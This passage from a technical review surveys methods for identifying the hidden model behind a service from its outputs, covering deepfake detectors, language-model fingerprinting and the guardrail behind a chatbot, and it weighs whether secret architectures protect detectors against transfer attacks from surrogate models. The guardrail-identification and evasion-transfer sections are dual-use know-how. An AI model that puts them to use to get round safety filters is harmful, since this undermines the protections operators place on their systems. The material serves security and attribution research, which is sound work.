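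Their own method tests the candidates together. It measures how far each candidate's answers are from the hidden model's on every prompt, then finds the candidate with the lowest distance relative to the average. To test whether that distance is unusually low, it shuffles each prompt's distances among the candidates 1,000 times. If at most 5% of the shuffles produce a relative distance at least as low, the method adds the closest candidate to its set of matches and repeats the process with the remaining candidates. It stops when the closest remaining candidate fails the test, so the set can be empty.

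In a test on language models, this method gave the right answer more than 95% of the time, including when that answer was "none". It can also return several names, which helps when the hidden model descends from a model that was itself a variant of another. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, it found both 96% of the time and returned 2.1 names on average.

The test would be hard to use on a commercial detector. The experiments used between 15,000 and 100,000 prompts. The shuffling also assumes that unrelated candidates are all equally far from the hidden model. This is rarely true of detectors, because some are more accurate than others or were trained on similar fakes. With thousands of images, an unrelated candidate only slightly closer than average could pass.

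### Recognising a variant that nobody has stored

The greedy method described earlier would rule out the right candidate if the operator had modified the model, because some of the answers would no longer match. For this "open world", Maho and colleagues use a statistical comparison instead:

1. Choose images at random from the most contested ones in a large collection.
2. Record the answers of the service and of each original model.
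3. Calculate the distance $D$ from the service to each original, using the measure based on mutual information.
4. Find the original with the smallest distance. If that distance is below a threshold $\tau$, name its family. If not, make no identification.

If $b$ is the black box and $m_i$ are the original models, the method picks

$$i^\star=\arg\min_i D(b,m_i)$$

and accepts it if $D(b,m_{i^\star})<\tau$. The 2022 preprint of Maho and colleagues prints "arg max" here, which would select the least similar model. The journal version has "arg min".

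To set the threshold, they put 30 of their 35 original classifiers in the database and used the other five, with their variants, as hidden models missing from it. They allowed the method to name a family in 5% of these cases, and repeated the experiment 20 times, leaving out a different five each time. This calibrates the threshold for the whole search, so the 5% does not grow with the number of candidates.

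The table gives the preprint's results for services that return only the top class. The first row is for confirming one suspected family, using a set of images that the suspected model classified with 30% accuracy. The last row is for identifying the kind of modification from six options once the family is known.

| Task | 20 images | 50 images | 100 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm a suspected family | 55.0% | 83.4% | 91.1% | 98.7% |
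| Name the family | – | 66.7% | 81.3% | 91.8% |
| Name the kind of modification | – | 68.3% | 76.1% | 82.5% |

The threshold accounts for most of the failures to name a family. Without it, the method named the right family 92.8% of the time with 100 images and 98.2% with 500. The journal version, which scales the distance slightly differently, gives 94.7% and 99.1%. With the threshold, Maho and colleagues saw no wrong names after 200 images when the family was in the database, but the method named no family in about 10% of cases. That seems acceptable, since the threshold also rejects 95% of the models missing from the database.

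Seeing more classes made identification harder. With 100 images, the method named the correct family 81.3% of the time when it saw only the top class, but 48.0% of the time when it saw the top five. It has to estimate how often each combination of answers occurs, and there are more combinations when each answer includes more classes. This is mildly encouraging for detectors, because it shows that right-or-wrong answers can be enough. But the classifiers were wrong on many of the images, and a good detector would give far fewer mistakes to compare.

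Success also depended on how the operator had modified the model. The next table shows how often 100 images were enough to confirm the right family, with 5% of unrelated models accepted by mistake.

| Modification | Random images | Most contested images |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored at half precision | 100% | 100% |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 91.4% | 97.1% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 85.3% | 94.1% |
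| Each image compressed as a JPEG first | 92.7% | 98.8% |
| Fewer colour levels in each image | 88.0% | 99.4% |
| Contrast of each image equalized | 77.4% | 100% |
| 1% to 4% of all weights removed | 69.5% | 93.7% |
| Randomized smoothing | 48.7% | 85.6% |

Randomized smoothing was the hardest to recognise. It adds random noise to 100 copies of the image and combines the model's predicted classes, which changes many of the borderline answers. Contested images were still enough to recognise six in seven variants.

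The fine-tuning in these tests was light. It used up to 50,000 images and kept the same 1,000 classes, so we can't infer much from the results about a public detector that an operator has retrained on a large new collection of fakes.

An outsider can control the rate of false matches but not the rate of missed ones. Maho and colleagues show that even if a variant and its original are both accurate, the distance between them has no useful upper limit. A result of "none of these" therefore doesn't prove that the operator built the detector independently.

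### The minimum distance to a family

If the database contains known variants, the distance to a family is the distance to its closest stored variant, as mentioned earlier. For a family $F$ with stored variants $v_1,\ldots,v_k$, this is

$$D(b,F)=\min_j D(b,v_j).$$

Suppose the service's distance is 0.62 to original A, 0.48 to a lightly pruned version of A and 0.55 to original B. Comparing the service with the originals alone would favour B. The minimum rule favours A's family, which is correct if the service runs a heavily pruned version of A.

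The choice of representative matters a great deal if the database has room for only one per family. With 100 images, Maho and colleagues confirmed the right family 91.1% of the time using the original model as the representative, but only 28.4% of the time using its most distant variant. For naming the kind of modification, using two representatives per kind instead of one raised the success rate with 500 images from 73.7% to 82.5%. The results for naming a family used only the originals, so they don't measure how much the minimum rule would have helped.

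The minimum rule also gives large families more chances to match by accident. If each stored entry independently had a false-match rate of 1%, a family with 30 entries would have a rate of 26%. Variants of one model behave alike, so the true rate would be much lower, but still above 1%. An outsider should store about the same number of variants for each family, or at least apply the minimum rule when calibrating the threshold.

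### Two detectors built on the same backbone

Many developers start from the same few public backbones. Suppose two developers fine-tune EfficientNet-B4 on faces made by different sets of generators. Both detectors start from the same image features, so they may miss some of the same fakes. But their output stages and training data differ, which also affects the scores. Neither detector is a variant of the other, and a high similarity between their scores can at most show that they share a backbone.

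The backbone can't be an entry in the database because it has no output for "fake", so the outsider can only compare the service with finished detectors. If the service is highly similar to one of them, it may run that detector or a variant of it, a separate detector with the same backbone, or a detector with a different backbone trained on the same images.

Maho and colleagues exclude transfer learning, in which a developer adapts a network to a new task, so their results don't help here. They know of no way to match two networks that perform different tasks if the outsider sees only the top classes.

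Nikolić and colleagues warn that independent models, such as two for medical diagnosis, can look related if they have similar training data or do the same specialised job. Poorly chosen controls make this worse. If the controls for a model that writes code are general-purpose language models, any other code model will look unusually similar by comparison. Controls that were secretly derived from the candidate cause the opposite error, because they make a real match look ordinary.

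The most informative controls for detectors would differ from the candidate in one respect at a time. In this made-up example, candidate A uses backbone 1 and training set 1, and the table gives each detector's similarity to three services.

| Detector | Service P | Service Q | Service R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Backbone 1, training set 1, trained again | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
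| Backbone 1, training set 2 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Backbone 2, training set 1 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Backbone 2, training set 2 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

- Service P is much closer to A than to a detector trained again from the same backbone and images, so it probably runs A or a variant of A.
- Service Q is about equally close to every detector with backbone 1, whatever the training images. The outsider can name the backbone but should not name A.
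- Service R is close to every detector trained on set 1, whatever the backbone. Its developer probably used the same or very similar images.

Without the controls, an outsider could mistake services Q and R, whose similarities to A are 0.68 and 0.66, for weak matches to A. The most important control for a claim about exact weights is the retrained detector, which has to start from the same pretrained weights as A, not just the same architecture.

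Training these controls takes work but no extra queries to the service. The 60 detectors that Mamede and colleagues built would be a good starting point, because they vary the backbone and the training data separately. Nobody seems to have published the similarities between such detectors' scores, so it is unclear whether the backbone or the training data usually matters more.

### Open-set results for language models

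The most recent tests with missing models are on language models. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) try to identify the model controlling an AI agent that visits a website. Instead of a CAPTCHA, the site shows the agent multiple-choice questions with no correct answer. For example, one asks the agent to choose an African animal, and different models have different favourites. The method records how often each known model picks each option, then names the model most likely to have given the agent's answers.

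With all 25 models in the database, Yan and colleagues identified the right one 99.0% of the time using ten questions. For the open-set test, they removed some models from the database at random and used 30 questions. They set the threshold to wrongly reject a chosen share of known models, whereas Maho and colleagues fixed the false-match rate.

| Models in the database | Missing models detected, 1% target | Missing models detected, 5% target | Known models named, 5% target |
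|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.5% | 97.9% | 95.0% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 95.3% | 94.3% |
| 15 | 83.3% | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 79.7% | 89.9% | 94.7% |

In tests with 20 known models, five missing models and a 5% target, the method detected missing models 89.9% of the time and falsely matched them the other 10.1%. It named known models 94.7% of the time. Raising the target to 10% increased the detection rate to 94.5% but lowered the naming rate to 89.8%.

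False matches became more common as the database grew, roughly as the multiple-comparison formula predicts. At the 1% target, the false-match rate rose from 4.5% with five known models to 20.3% with 20. If the comparisons were independent and each had the false-match rate implied by the 4.5% figure, 20 comparisons would give 16.8%.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, studied a harder case, in which the missing models were close relatives of known ones. They identified the language model behind a coding agent's harness (the software that runs the model's commands and returns the results) from how the agent worked on three pairs of small programming tasks. In one pair, a test ran normally in one task and failed temporarily the first time in the other. The method recorded what the agent did, such as whether it investigated the failure or just tried again, and summarized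 six runs in 272 numbers.

With 24 known models, the method identified the right one 91.4% to 98.9% of the time, depending on the harness. For the open-set test, 16 models stayed in the database. Four others served as examples of missing models while the acceptance rule was being developed, and the last four were saved for the final test. All eight missing models came from families that were in the database, such as GPT and Claude.

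The acceptance rule uses a logistic model to combine the strength of the best match, its lead over the rivals and its distance from the stored examples into one score. The threshold for accepting a match is set on separate data. Across three harnesses, the method correctly named 70.8% to 75.8% of known models and wrongly accepted a match for 11.7% to 15.0% of models missing from the candidates. A stricter version reduced false acceptances to 2.5% but correctly named only 58.8% of known models.

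Wang and colleagues also tested LLMmap, an earlier method that rejects models by their distance from the known ones. It wrongly accepted 90% to 100% of the missing models. The comparison is somewhat unfair because LLMmap didn't get the four missing models used for development, but it shows that a rejection rule can fail. The false-acceptance rates for both methods come from only four missing models, so a single confusing one could account for most of the errors.

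Detectors probably have the same two problems, though these percentages don't apply to them because they give only a single score for a narrower task. A larger database makes false matches more likely, and a new version of a known detector is harder to reject as a match than an unrelated detector.

### How often a named match is right

The reliability of a match also depends on how often the hidden model is in the database at all. Let $\pi$ be the share of services whose model is in the database, $t$ the chance of naming such a model correctly, and $f$ the chance of a false match for a missing model. Ignoring the cases in which a known model gets another known model's name, the chance that a named match is right is

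$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

| Results used | Half of models in the database | One in ten in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Maho and colleagues, 500 images | 95% | 67% |
| Yan and colleagues, 20 known models, 5% target | 90% | 51% |
| Wang and colleagues, harness with the most false acceptances | 83% | 36% |

If most vendors train their own detectors and keep them private, the right-hand column is more realistic, and even a good method would often lead to the wrong model. Outside information can help a lot. If a vendor discloses its detector's backbone, as Hive does in its model card with EfficientNet-B4, an outsider can limit the database to detectors built on that backbone. This makes the search smaller and raises the chance that the right model is in it, but the remaining candidates are the hardest to tell apart.

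## Predicting the architecture when scores or an exact reference are missing

A nearest-match search can only name a model in the database. If a vendor trained its own detector and kept it private, the correct answer is "none of these", which reveals very little about the detector. An outsider may still be able to predict its backbone or other properties by learning how those properties affect models' outputs in general. One way is to train a metamodel, a second classifier that takes a model's outputs as its input and predicts the model's properties:

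1. Train many models and record each one's attributes, meaning its architecture and training settings.
2. Send all of them the same probe set and store their outputs.
3. Train the metamodel to predict the attributes from the outputs.
4. Send the probe set to the hidden model and run the metamodel on its outputs.

The hidden model doesn't have to be one of the trained models, but it does have to resemble them.

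### Eleven thousand digit classifiers

*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method. Its experiments used classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, because each takes only about five minutes to train. Every network had a few convolutional layers, then a few fully connected layers (in which every unit uses all the outputs of the previous layer), then an output for each of the ten digits.

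They varied 12 attributes, which could be combined in 18,144 ways: eight of the architecture, two of the training procedure and two of the training data. They trained 10,000 networks, which took 40 days on a graphics card, and discarded those with an accuracy below 98%. After adding ensembles, which are groups of otherwise identical networks, they had 11,282 models. They usually trained the metamodel on 5,000 of these and used 1,000 others as black boxes.

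Discarding the weak networks left only those with 98.0% to 99.5% accuracy. Typical accuracy hardly differed between architectures, so the metamodel could not have predicted the architecture from accuracy alone.

In the simplest version, the probe set is 100 random digit images. Each network returns ten probabilities per image, so the metamodel receives 1,000 numbers. If $f$ is a known network, $y^a$ is the true value of its attribute $a$, and $m_\theta^a$ is the metamodel's prediction, training looks for the metamodel weights $\theta$ that minimize

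$$\mathbb{E}_{f}\left[\sum_{a=1}^{12} L\big(m_\theta^a(f(x_1),\ldots,f(x_n)),\,y^a\big)\right],$$

where $L$ is a penalty for wrong predictions and $\mathbb{E}_f$ is the average over the known networks.

In a stronger version, training adjusts the images $x_1,\ldots,x_n$ as well as $\theta$, to find inputs that reveal more about the attributes. This requires the weights of the known networks, but only outputs from the hidden one. The learned images don't look like ordinary digits, so an operator could notice them more easily.

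The table gives the percentage accuracy for eight of the attributes and the average over all 12. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch of a layer's output, and dropout randomly switches off units during training.

| Attribute | Guessing | Probabilities | Ranking of digits | Top digit only | Probabilities, learned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling or not | 50.0 | 94.9 | 90.8 | 58.8 | 99.5 |
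| Dropout or not | 50.0 | 94.6 | 93.8 | 56.9 | 95.8 |
| Filter size | 50.0 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 49.9 | 97.7 |
| Activation function | 25.0 | 80.6 | 63.7 | 31.2 | 88.4 |
| Fully connected layers | 33.3 | 77.3 | 73.7 | 33.7 | 80.2 |
| Convolutional layers | 33.3 | 67.1 | 63.0 | 38.9 | 80.3 |
| Batch size in training | 33.3 | 50.4 | 47.0 | 35.3 | 54.3 |
| Ensemble or not | 50.0 | 54.0 | 62.4 | 50.0 | 60.2 |
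| Average of all 12 | 34.9 | 73.4 | 69.7 | 39.5 | 80.1 |

These averages are for one attribute at a time, and getting a whole architecture right is much harder. If the metamodel's errors on the first six attributes in the table are independent, it gets all six right for about 32% of networks with ordinary images and 53% with learned ones. Guessing among the 288 possible combinations would succeed 0.3% of the time.

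When the metamodel got the number of layers wrong, it was usually off by only one. Querying with more images improved accuracy up to about 500 images, and it hardly mattered which random images Oh and colleagues used. Accuracy was still rising slowly when the metamodel was trained on 5,000 known networks, so the training population limited the method more than the number of queries did.

### What a two-class label leaves out

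With only the most likely digit, the metamodel's advantage over guessing was 12% of its advantage with the probabilities. The least likely digit was more informative, giving an average accuracy of 54.4%. Lower-ranked classes were also more informative in Maho and colleagues' experiments.

A detector has only two classes, so its least likely label is always the opposite of its most likely one, and a ranking adds nothing to the label. For a detector that returns only labels, the relevant average is therefore 39.5%, not 69.7%. For a detector that returns a score, 73.4% is probably too optimistic, because each image provides one number instead of ten.

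Learned images can partly make up for the lack of scores. Oh and colleagues also designed single images for which a digit classifier's label indicates something about its architecture. For example, networks with max pooling tended to label one such image "1", and networks without it "0". This label correctly predicted whether a network used max pooling 94.8% of the time. The average accuracy over all 12 attributes, using a separate image for each, was 52.7%. The same method could in principle work on a detector, but with two labels, each image could only separate two possibilities. Each image would also have to work after the service resized and compressed it, which the digit experiments didn't include.

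### Families of ImageNet networks

Oh and colleagues also tested 19 public ImageNet classifiers from five families: SqueezeNet, VGG, VGG with batch normalization (which rescales the values inside the network), ResNet and DenseNet. In each trial, they held back one network from each family and trained the metamodel on the other 14. It identified the right family 90.4% of the time with 100 images and 94.8% with 1,000, compared with 20% by guessing.

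This result is more encouraging for predicting a detector's architecture than the digit experiment, because developers build detectors on networks like these, and 14 known networks were enough. But all 19 networks had learned the same 1,000 ImageNet classes, and each returned 1,000 probabilities per image.

Predicting the family also made a later attack slightly more effective. The hidden classifier misclassified 82.2% of images altered to fool several families, 85.7% of those aimed at the predicted family, 86.2% of those aimed at the true family, and 100% of those aimed at the hidden network itself.

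Kalin, Ciolino and colleagues (2020), in *Black Box to White Box*, did even better with seven public ImageNet networks, using the output for a single image. Their average precision, which is 1 when a classifier ranks every correct match above every wrong one, was 0.99 on nine of the ten collections of input images and 0.84 on the tenth, which had only five images. But each architecture had just one set of weights, which supplied the outputs for both training and testing. The experiment therefore shows that the classifier could recognise seven particular networks, which is easier than recognising seven architectures.

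For two language models, accuracy was only about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Kalin and colleagues also warn that the method may only match a modified architecture to the most similar known one. A metamodel has the same weakness as a closed-set search, because it always picks one of the answers it has learned.

### Four networks and a ranking

The Korean study *Model Type Inference Attack Using Output of Black-Box AI Model* (An and Choi, 2022) considers only four candidates: a ResNet, a VGGNet, an AlexNet and a simple convolutional network. An and Choi trained each on 30,000 MNIST digits, ran another 30,000 digits through all four, and trained a classifier on the resulting 120,000 outputs. The classifier predicts the architecture from a network's output for a single image, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

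An and Choi's "black-box" setting is fairly generous, because the service returns all ten digits in order of probability, though not the probabilities themselves. The classifier identified the right network 66.9% of the time from this ranking alone. Accuracy rose to 82.8% when they also marked each digit 1 if it was in the upper half of the ranking and 0 if it was in the lower half.

The marks add no information, because anyone can work them out from the ranking. The improvement probably means the original classifier had not fully used the ranking. Similar marks also raised accuracy from 80.7% to 88.4% when the service returned probabilities.

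As with Kalin and colleagues, the same four trained networks supplied the outputs for both training and testing. A ResNet retrained from a different random start might have given quite different rankings. An and Choi say that more candidates or more classes could also change the results. The 82.8% can't be applied to detectors, because ranking two classes gives no more information than the predicted label.

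### When the hidden model learned from different data

An outsider rarely knows how a vendor trained its detector. Oh and colleagues tested how well the metamodel works on networks unlike those it learned from, and measured the share of its advantage over guessing that remained:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy on the new kind of network}-\text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy on the familiar kind}-\text{accuracy of guessing}}.$$

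| Networks used to train the metamodel | Hidden networks | Advantage kept with ordinary images | Advantage kept with learned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 convolutional layers | 4 convolutional layers | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 2 or 3 layers of each kind | 4 layers of each kind | 77.1% | 80.7% |
| Trained on two quarters of the digits | Trained on the other two quarters | 83.5% | 89.3% |
| Two training algorithms, batches of 64 or 128 | A third algorithm, batches of 256 | 64.2% | 70.0% |

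These results look good, but they exclude the attributes that changed. A metamodel trained only on networks with two or three convolutional layers can't predict four, even if it predicts every other attribute correctly. All the networks were also trained on MNIST, so their training data were very similar even when no two networks shared an image.

In *DREAM*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) changed the training data much more. They trained a metamodel on classifiers of cartoons, then tested it on three hidden classifiers with the same architecture, one trained on cartoons, one on photographs and one on sketches. Its average accuracy was about 80% for the cartoon classifier but only about 40% for the other two, which is close to guessing. The different training data had changed the outputs so much that the metamodel could no longer recognise the architecture.

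Three hidden models is a small sample, but a larger experiment gave similar results. Li and colleagues trained thousands of classifiers on each of seven collections, three of objects in different styles and four of handwritten digits. They left out each collection in turn, trained a metamodel on classifiers from the other collections of the same kind, and tested it on 1,000 classifiers from the one left out. An ordinary metamodel predicted nine attributes with an average accuracy of 43% to 50%, compared with 39.8% for guessing, so training on several collections did not solve the problem.

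The paper's own method, also called DREAM, adds a network that transforms the outputs before the metamodel uses them. This network is trained to hide which collection a model learned from. Adding it raised the average accuracy to between 48% and 57%. Batch normalization was the easiest attribute to predict, at 60% to 91%, compared with 50% by guessing. Accuracy for the number of convolutional layers was only 38% to 44%, compared with 33% by guessing.

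This is a serious problem for identifying detectors, because vendors rarely publish their collections of real and fake images. The hidden detector may have been trained on images from different generators than any of the outsider's models. Oh and colleagues' 90.4% for ImageNet families therefore can't be used as an estimate for commercial detectors.

A researcher could use the 60 detectors that Mamede and colleagues built to test whether a metamodel can identify the backbone of a detector trained on unfamiliar data. They could train the metamodel on the 48 detectors from four of the training sets, then check whether it can name the backbones of the 12 trained on the fifth. Nobody seems to have published such a test. If the metamodel failed, it would be of little use against a service with unknown training data.

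Forty-eight detectors is a small training set, but Helm and colleagues used 50 language models to train a classifier that tells whether a model has been fine-tuned on questions about politics, and tested it on other models. They calculated the distances between the models' answers, used those distances to give each model a position in eight-dimensional space, and trained the classifier only on the positions.

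Fewer dimensions make it easier to learn from few models. For a simple linear classifier, under standard assumptions, Helm and colleagues give an extra error of order $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ the number of known models. Doubling the number of known models would roughly halve that error, but it would not help with a hidden detector whose training data differ from those of every known model.

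### Tests that need no training population

Some methods test directly for a property of the model. *Sniffer* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that sorts the models behind prediction services into four broad types: decision trees, linear models, kernel models (which compare inputs using a similarity function) and neural networks.

The tool has a different test for each model type. A decision tree has a limited number of leaves, each with a fixed score, so a small change to the input often leaves the score exactly the same. For a linear model, the tool can solve a set of equations to find weights that reproduce the scores. It also tries to distinguish convolutional, fully connected and recurrent neural networks by checking which local substitute produces the altered inputs that work best against the service.

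The paper is a software demonstration and gives no accuracy figures. The test for decision trees could easily misidentify a neural network as a decision tree if a service rounds its scores, because the network's rounded score may also stay the same after a small change. Sniffer would be most useful for something like a malware detector that works from a table of file properties, where any of the four types is plausible. A modern image detector is almost certainly a neural network, so most of the tests would reveal nothing new.

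Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, estimated the size of language models using only the log-probability of each token the model produced and the time it took to respond. A language model calculates the score of each possible next token as a weighted sum of the same $d$ internal numbers, where $d$ is called the hidden dimension. A large table of scores therefore contains a pattern from which $d$ can be estimated.

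Across 32 open models, the estimates of $d$ were wrong by 23% on average. They were exact for four models and within 10% for 12. Using response times as well, Ellis and colleagues estimated the number of layers and the total number of weights with an average error of about 53% for models with at least three billion weights. That accuracy is enough to distinguish a small model from a very large one, but not to identify the architecture. The method was also expensive, because models with billions of weights required more than 200 billion tokens.

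The method for estimating $d$ won't work on a detector that returns one number, because its table of scores has a single column whether $d$ is 100 or 10,000. Response times could give a rough idea of the detector's size, but they also depend on the vendor's hardware and how busy the service is.

### When only refusals are visible

A guardrail is a detector that checks a chatbot's prompts or replies for unsafe content. Users usually don't see its score, only an ordinary reply or a refusal, and this outcome carries at most one bit of information about the score. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that a refusal may come from the guardrail or from the language model itself, and telling these apart from outside is a separate research problem.

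*Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a chatbot uses a particular guardrail or a derivative of it, such as a fine-tuned version. The method checks one suspected guardrail at a time, so an outsider with several candidates has to repeat it for each. The outsider also needs a copy of each suspected guardrail, which is realistic for the many guardrails with public weights.

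The test uses prompts that the suspected guardrail rejects but that other guardrails and language models should accept. If the chatbot refuses them about as often as the suspected guardrail rejects them, the two probably match. Let $r$ be the share of prompts the chatbot refuses and $r_t$ the share the suspected guardrail rejects when tested directly. The match score is

$$MS=\left(\frac{\min(r,r_t)}{r_t}\right)^2,$$

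and Yang and colleagues report a match if it is above 0.5.

Suppose the suspected guardrail rejects 45 of 50 prompts. If the chatbot refuses 36, the score is $(0.72/0.90)^2=0.64$, which counts as a match. If it refuses 27, the score is 0.36, which doesn't. To count as a match, the chatbot has to refuse at least 71% as many prompts as the suspected guardrail rejects.

Yang and colleagues tested four suspected guardrails: WildGuard and three versions of LlamaGuard. They built 11 chatbots on the language model Llama 3.1 and 11 on GPT-4o. In each group, one chatbot had no guardrail and the other ten each had a different one. The test was right in every case, both for guardrails that check prompts and for those that check replies. The choice of language model made almost no difference when the guardrail checked prompts.

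The individual scores show how clear the results were:

| Suspected guardrail | Guardrail in the chatbot | Where it was | Match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | WildGuard | Checking prompts | 1.00 |
| WildGuard | Any other, or none | Checking prompts | At most 0.05 |
| LlamaGuard | AegisDefensive, fine-tuned from LlamaGuard | Checking prompts | 1.00 |
| LlamaGuard | AegisPermissive, fine-tuned from LlamaGuard | Checking prompts | 0.81 |
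| LlamaGuard2 | LlamaGuard3 | Checking prompts | 0.22 |
| LlamaGuard2 | LlamaGuard3 | Checking replies | 0.44 |

The Aegis results show that the test can recognise a model's family even after fine-tuning, but that a match doesn't identify the exact weights. Guardrails that check replies are harder to test because they receive only what the language model writes. The wrong version of LlamaGuard scored 0.44, which is uncomfortably close to the threshold.

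Many real chatbots have one guardrail for prompts and another for replies. Yang and colleagues built 36 chatbots on Llama 3.1, covering every combination in which each position had one of five guardrails or none. Accuracy was again 1.00 for both tests.

For each language model, 38 of the 44 pairings were between a suspected guardrail and either an unrelated guardrail or no guardrail. With so few of these pairings, finding no false matches can at best rule out false-match rates above about 8%.

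Because the match score uses the smaller of $r$ and $r_t$, a chatbot that refuses everything scores 1 for every suspected guardrail. A filter that rejects most of the test prompts for some other reason would also produce a false match. An outsider should therefore also send harmless prompts and check that the chatbot doesn't match several unrelated guardrails.

The study covers only guardrails that are themselves models, not rule-based filters. Yang and colleagues describe identifying a fully proprietary guardrail as a harder problem. They also built all the chatbots themselves, so the results don't show how well the test works on a commercial service.

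The same approach could help with other detectors that return only labels, but each suspect needs its own set of inputs, as with boundary images.

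## Whether a secret architecture protects a detector

Operators hide which network a detector uses mainly to make it harder for outsiders to alter a fake so that the detector passes it as real. Identifying the network from its scores would remove that secrecy. The operator's loss would depend on how much protection the secrecy gave, which several recent experiments on fake-image detectors have measured fairly directly.

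### Why operators keep detectors private

MeVer is a web service that checks images and videos for deepfakes. *The MeVer DeepFake Detection Service* (Baxevanakis, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for keeping its code and weights private and admitting only approved users. Publishing the code and weights would make white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the model, very easy, and the developers have too little computing power to serve the general public or withstand a deliberate flood of requests.

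The second reason has little to do with the architecture, because limiting users and requests would work just as well if everybody knew the design. The evidence for the first reason is a test of three white-box attacks. Before any attack, the service's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on fakes and on real videos) was 70% to 85% on three collections of videos. The mildest attack did not change this. The strongest lowered balanced accuracy to 50% to 51%, which is no better than guessing, although it left visible traces.

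Yet the same paper describes the detector in detail. MeVer averages the outputs of five networks, four built on EfficientNet-B4 and one on EfficientNet-V2-M, and the paper names the training data and gives the size to which the service resizes each face. MeVer keeps only the weights secret, so an outsider who identified the architecture from the scores would learn nothing that the paper doesn't already state. Other operators disclose less. Baxevanakis and colleagues mention DuckDuckGoose, which sells a deepfake detector without describing its architecture or training data.

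Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) argue in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* that a detector becomes easier to evade as more people can use it. They rank five levels of exposure, listed here from most to least.

| Level | What outsiders have | Expected consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly shared trained model | The design and the weights | Any determined adversary can hide the traces that the detector looks for |
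| Open access queries | Almost unlimited answers from the detector | Determined adversaries will eventually find a way past it |
| Public untrained model | The design without the weights | Evasion may take much more effort than it would with the weights |
| Controlled access service | Answers, for approved users only | Trusted parties can share results without weakening the detector much |
| Private use | Nothing, perhaps not even the knowledge that it exists | The detector still does badly on kinds of fakes that were missing from its training data |

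A detector that anyone can query freely ranks as more exposed than one whose design is public but whose weights and answers are not. By this ranking, a service that already allows unlimited queries would not become much more exposed if an attacker worked out its architecture. It would become much more exposed if the attacker found that it runs a public model unchanged, because the attacker could then download the weights. That would put the detector at the top level of exposure even if its operator had published nothing. The ranking is a judgement that draws on workshops with ten people from news organizations, technology companies and human rights work, and no experiment tested it.

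Secrecy can't make a weak detector strong, as the last row illustrates. In a deepfake detection competition that Facebook funded, the entry that ranked first on the company's own test videos was about 83% accurate on them. On videos from real users, which nobody had made to evade the detectors, it was only about 57% accurate and ranked 905th. The top-ranked entry on the users' videos was about 65% accurate.

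### Designing a detector as if everyone knew how it works

Security researchers have long been suspicious of defences that depend on a secret design. Frank and Schönherr (2021) use this reasoning to justify publishing detection research in *WaveFake*, a collection of generated speech for training audio detectors. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule that an encryption scheme should stay secure even if the adversary knows everything about it except the secret key. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) meets this requirement. Its full specification is public, and the US government still uses it to encrypt documents. Researchers who propose a machine-learning defence are now advised to test it against attackers who know exactly how it works.

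Frank and Schönherr think attackers will eventually adapt to any defence, so withholding research mainly holds back people building better defences. But they are writing about research, not about whether a company should reveal which model it runs, and they accept that complete openness is impossible.

The comparison with encryption is also imperfect because a detector has nothing quite like a key. Its weights come closest, but they are learned, often from a public backbone and public images, so an outsider can train a model that behaves similarly, which may be enough for evasion. An AES key is a random number, and a key that is almost right is useless. Its owner can also replace it instantly, whereas replacing a detector's weights means training again, and the new weights may have the same weaknesses.

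Leibowicz and colleagues answer the critics of obscurity by arguing that fraud prevention often depends on keeping methods secret for a while. But they don't recommend total secrecy, because if developers share too little, fewer people will research detection and most defenders will be stuck with outdated tools. They propose a compromise called "goldilocks exposure". Developers would reserve the strongest detectors for the few cases that could affect millions of people and offer weaker ones more widely, because adversaries can learn something about a detector each time it is used.

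Both sides expect secrecy to protect a detector only temporarily. They disagree about whether the delay outweighs the drawbacks of secrecy, which depends partly on how much an attacker gains by knowing the architecture.

### What an attacker gains by imitating the target

An attacker without access to the hidden detector can alter images to fool a surrogate, a model they do have, and hope that the same images also fool the detector. How often this works is called transfer. Knowing the detector's architecture helps the attacker only if transfer depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the detector, and the stronger that dependence, the more it helps.

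Mamede and colleagues built their 60 detectors to measure this. Four of the five training sets each contained one kind of fake: swapped faces, faces with borrowed expressions, entirely generated faces or edited faces. The fifth combined all four. Each detector served as a surrogate for the other 59, which makes 3,540 pairs. The pairs are ordered because A may be a better surrogate for B than B is for A.

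For each pair, they measured two attacks, AutoAttack (AA) and CW-EOT, on the same 2,000 fakes. The transfer rate is the share of fakes that the target detected before the alteration but classified as real after it. Both attacks succeeded against the surrogate itself more than 99.7% of the time on average, so low transfer can't be explained by attacks that simply didn't work.

Mamede and colleagues compared pairs that share a backbone with pairs that don't but are otherwise alike, because other differences between the two groups could make the comparison misleading. For example, the surrogates might all be pretrained on ImageNet and trained on swapped faces, while the targets are all pretrained on face recognition and trained on edited faces. Six backbones on each side give 36 pairs, six of which share a backbone. The difference in average transfer between those six and the other 30 is one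 estimate, and the published figure for backbones is the average of 90 such estimates.

The table gives the increase in transfer, in percentage points, when surrogate and target share a property. The 95% confidence intervals are in parentheses.

| Shared property | AA | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.34 (18.9 to 25.8) | 13.48 (9.7 to 17.3) |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.39 (7.6 to 11.2) | 21.25 (16.4 to 26.1) |
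| Training data | 3.19 (1.7 to 4.7) | 19.03 (14.6 to 23.5) |
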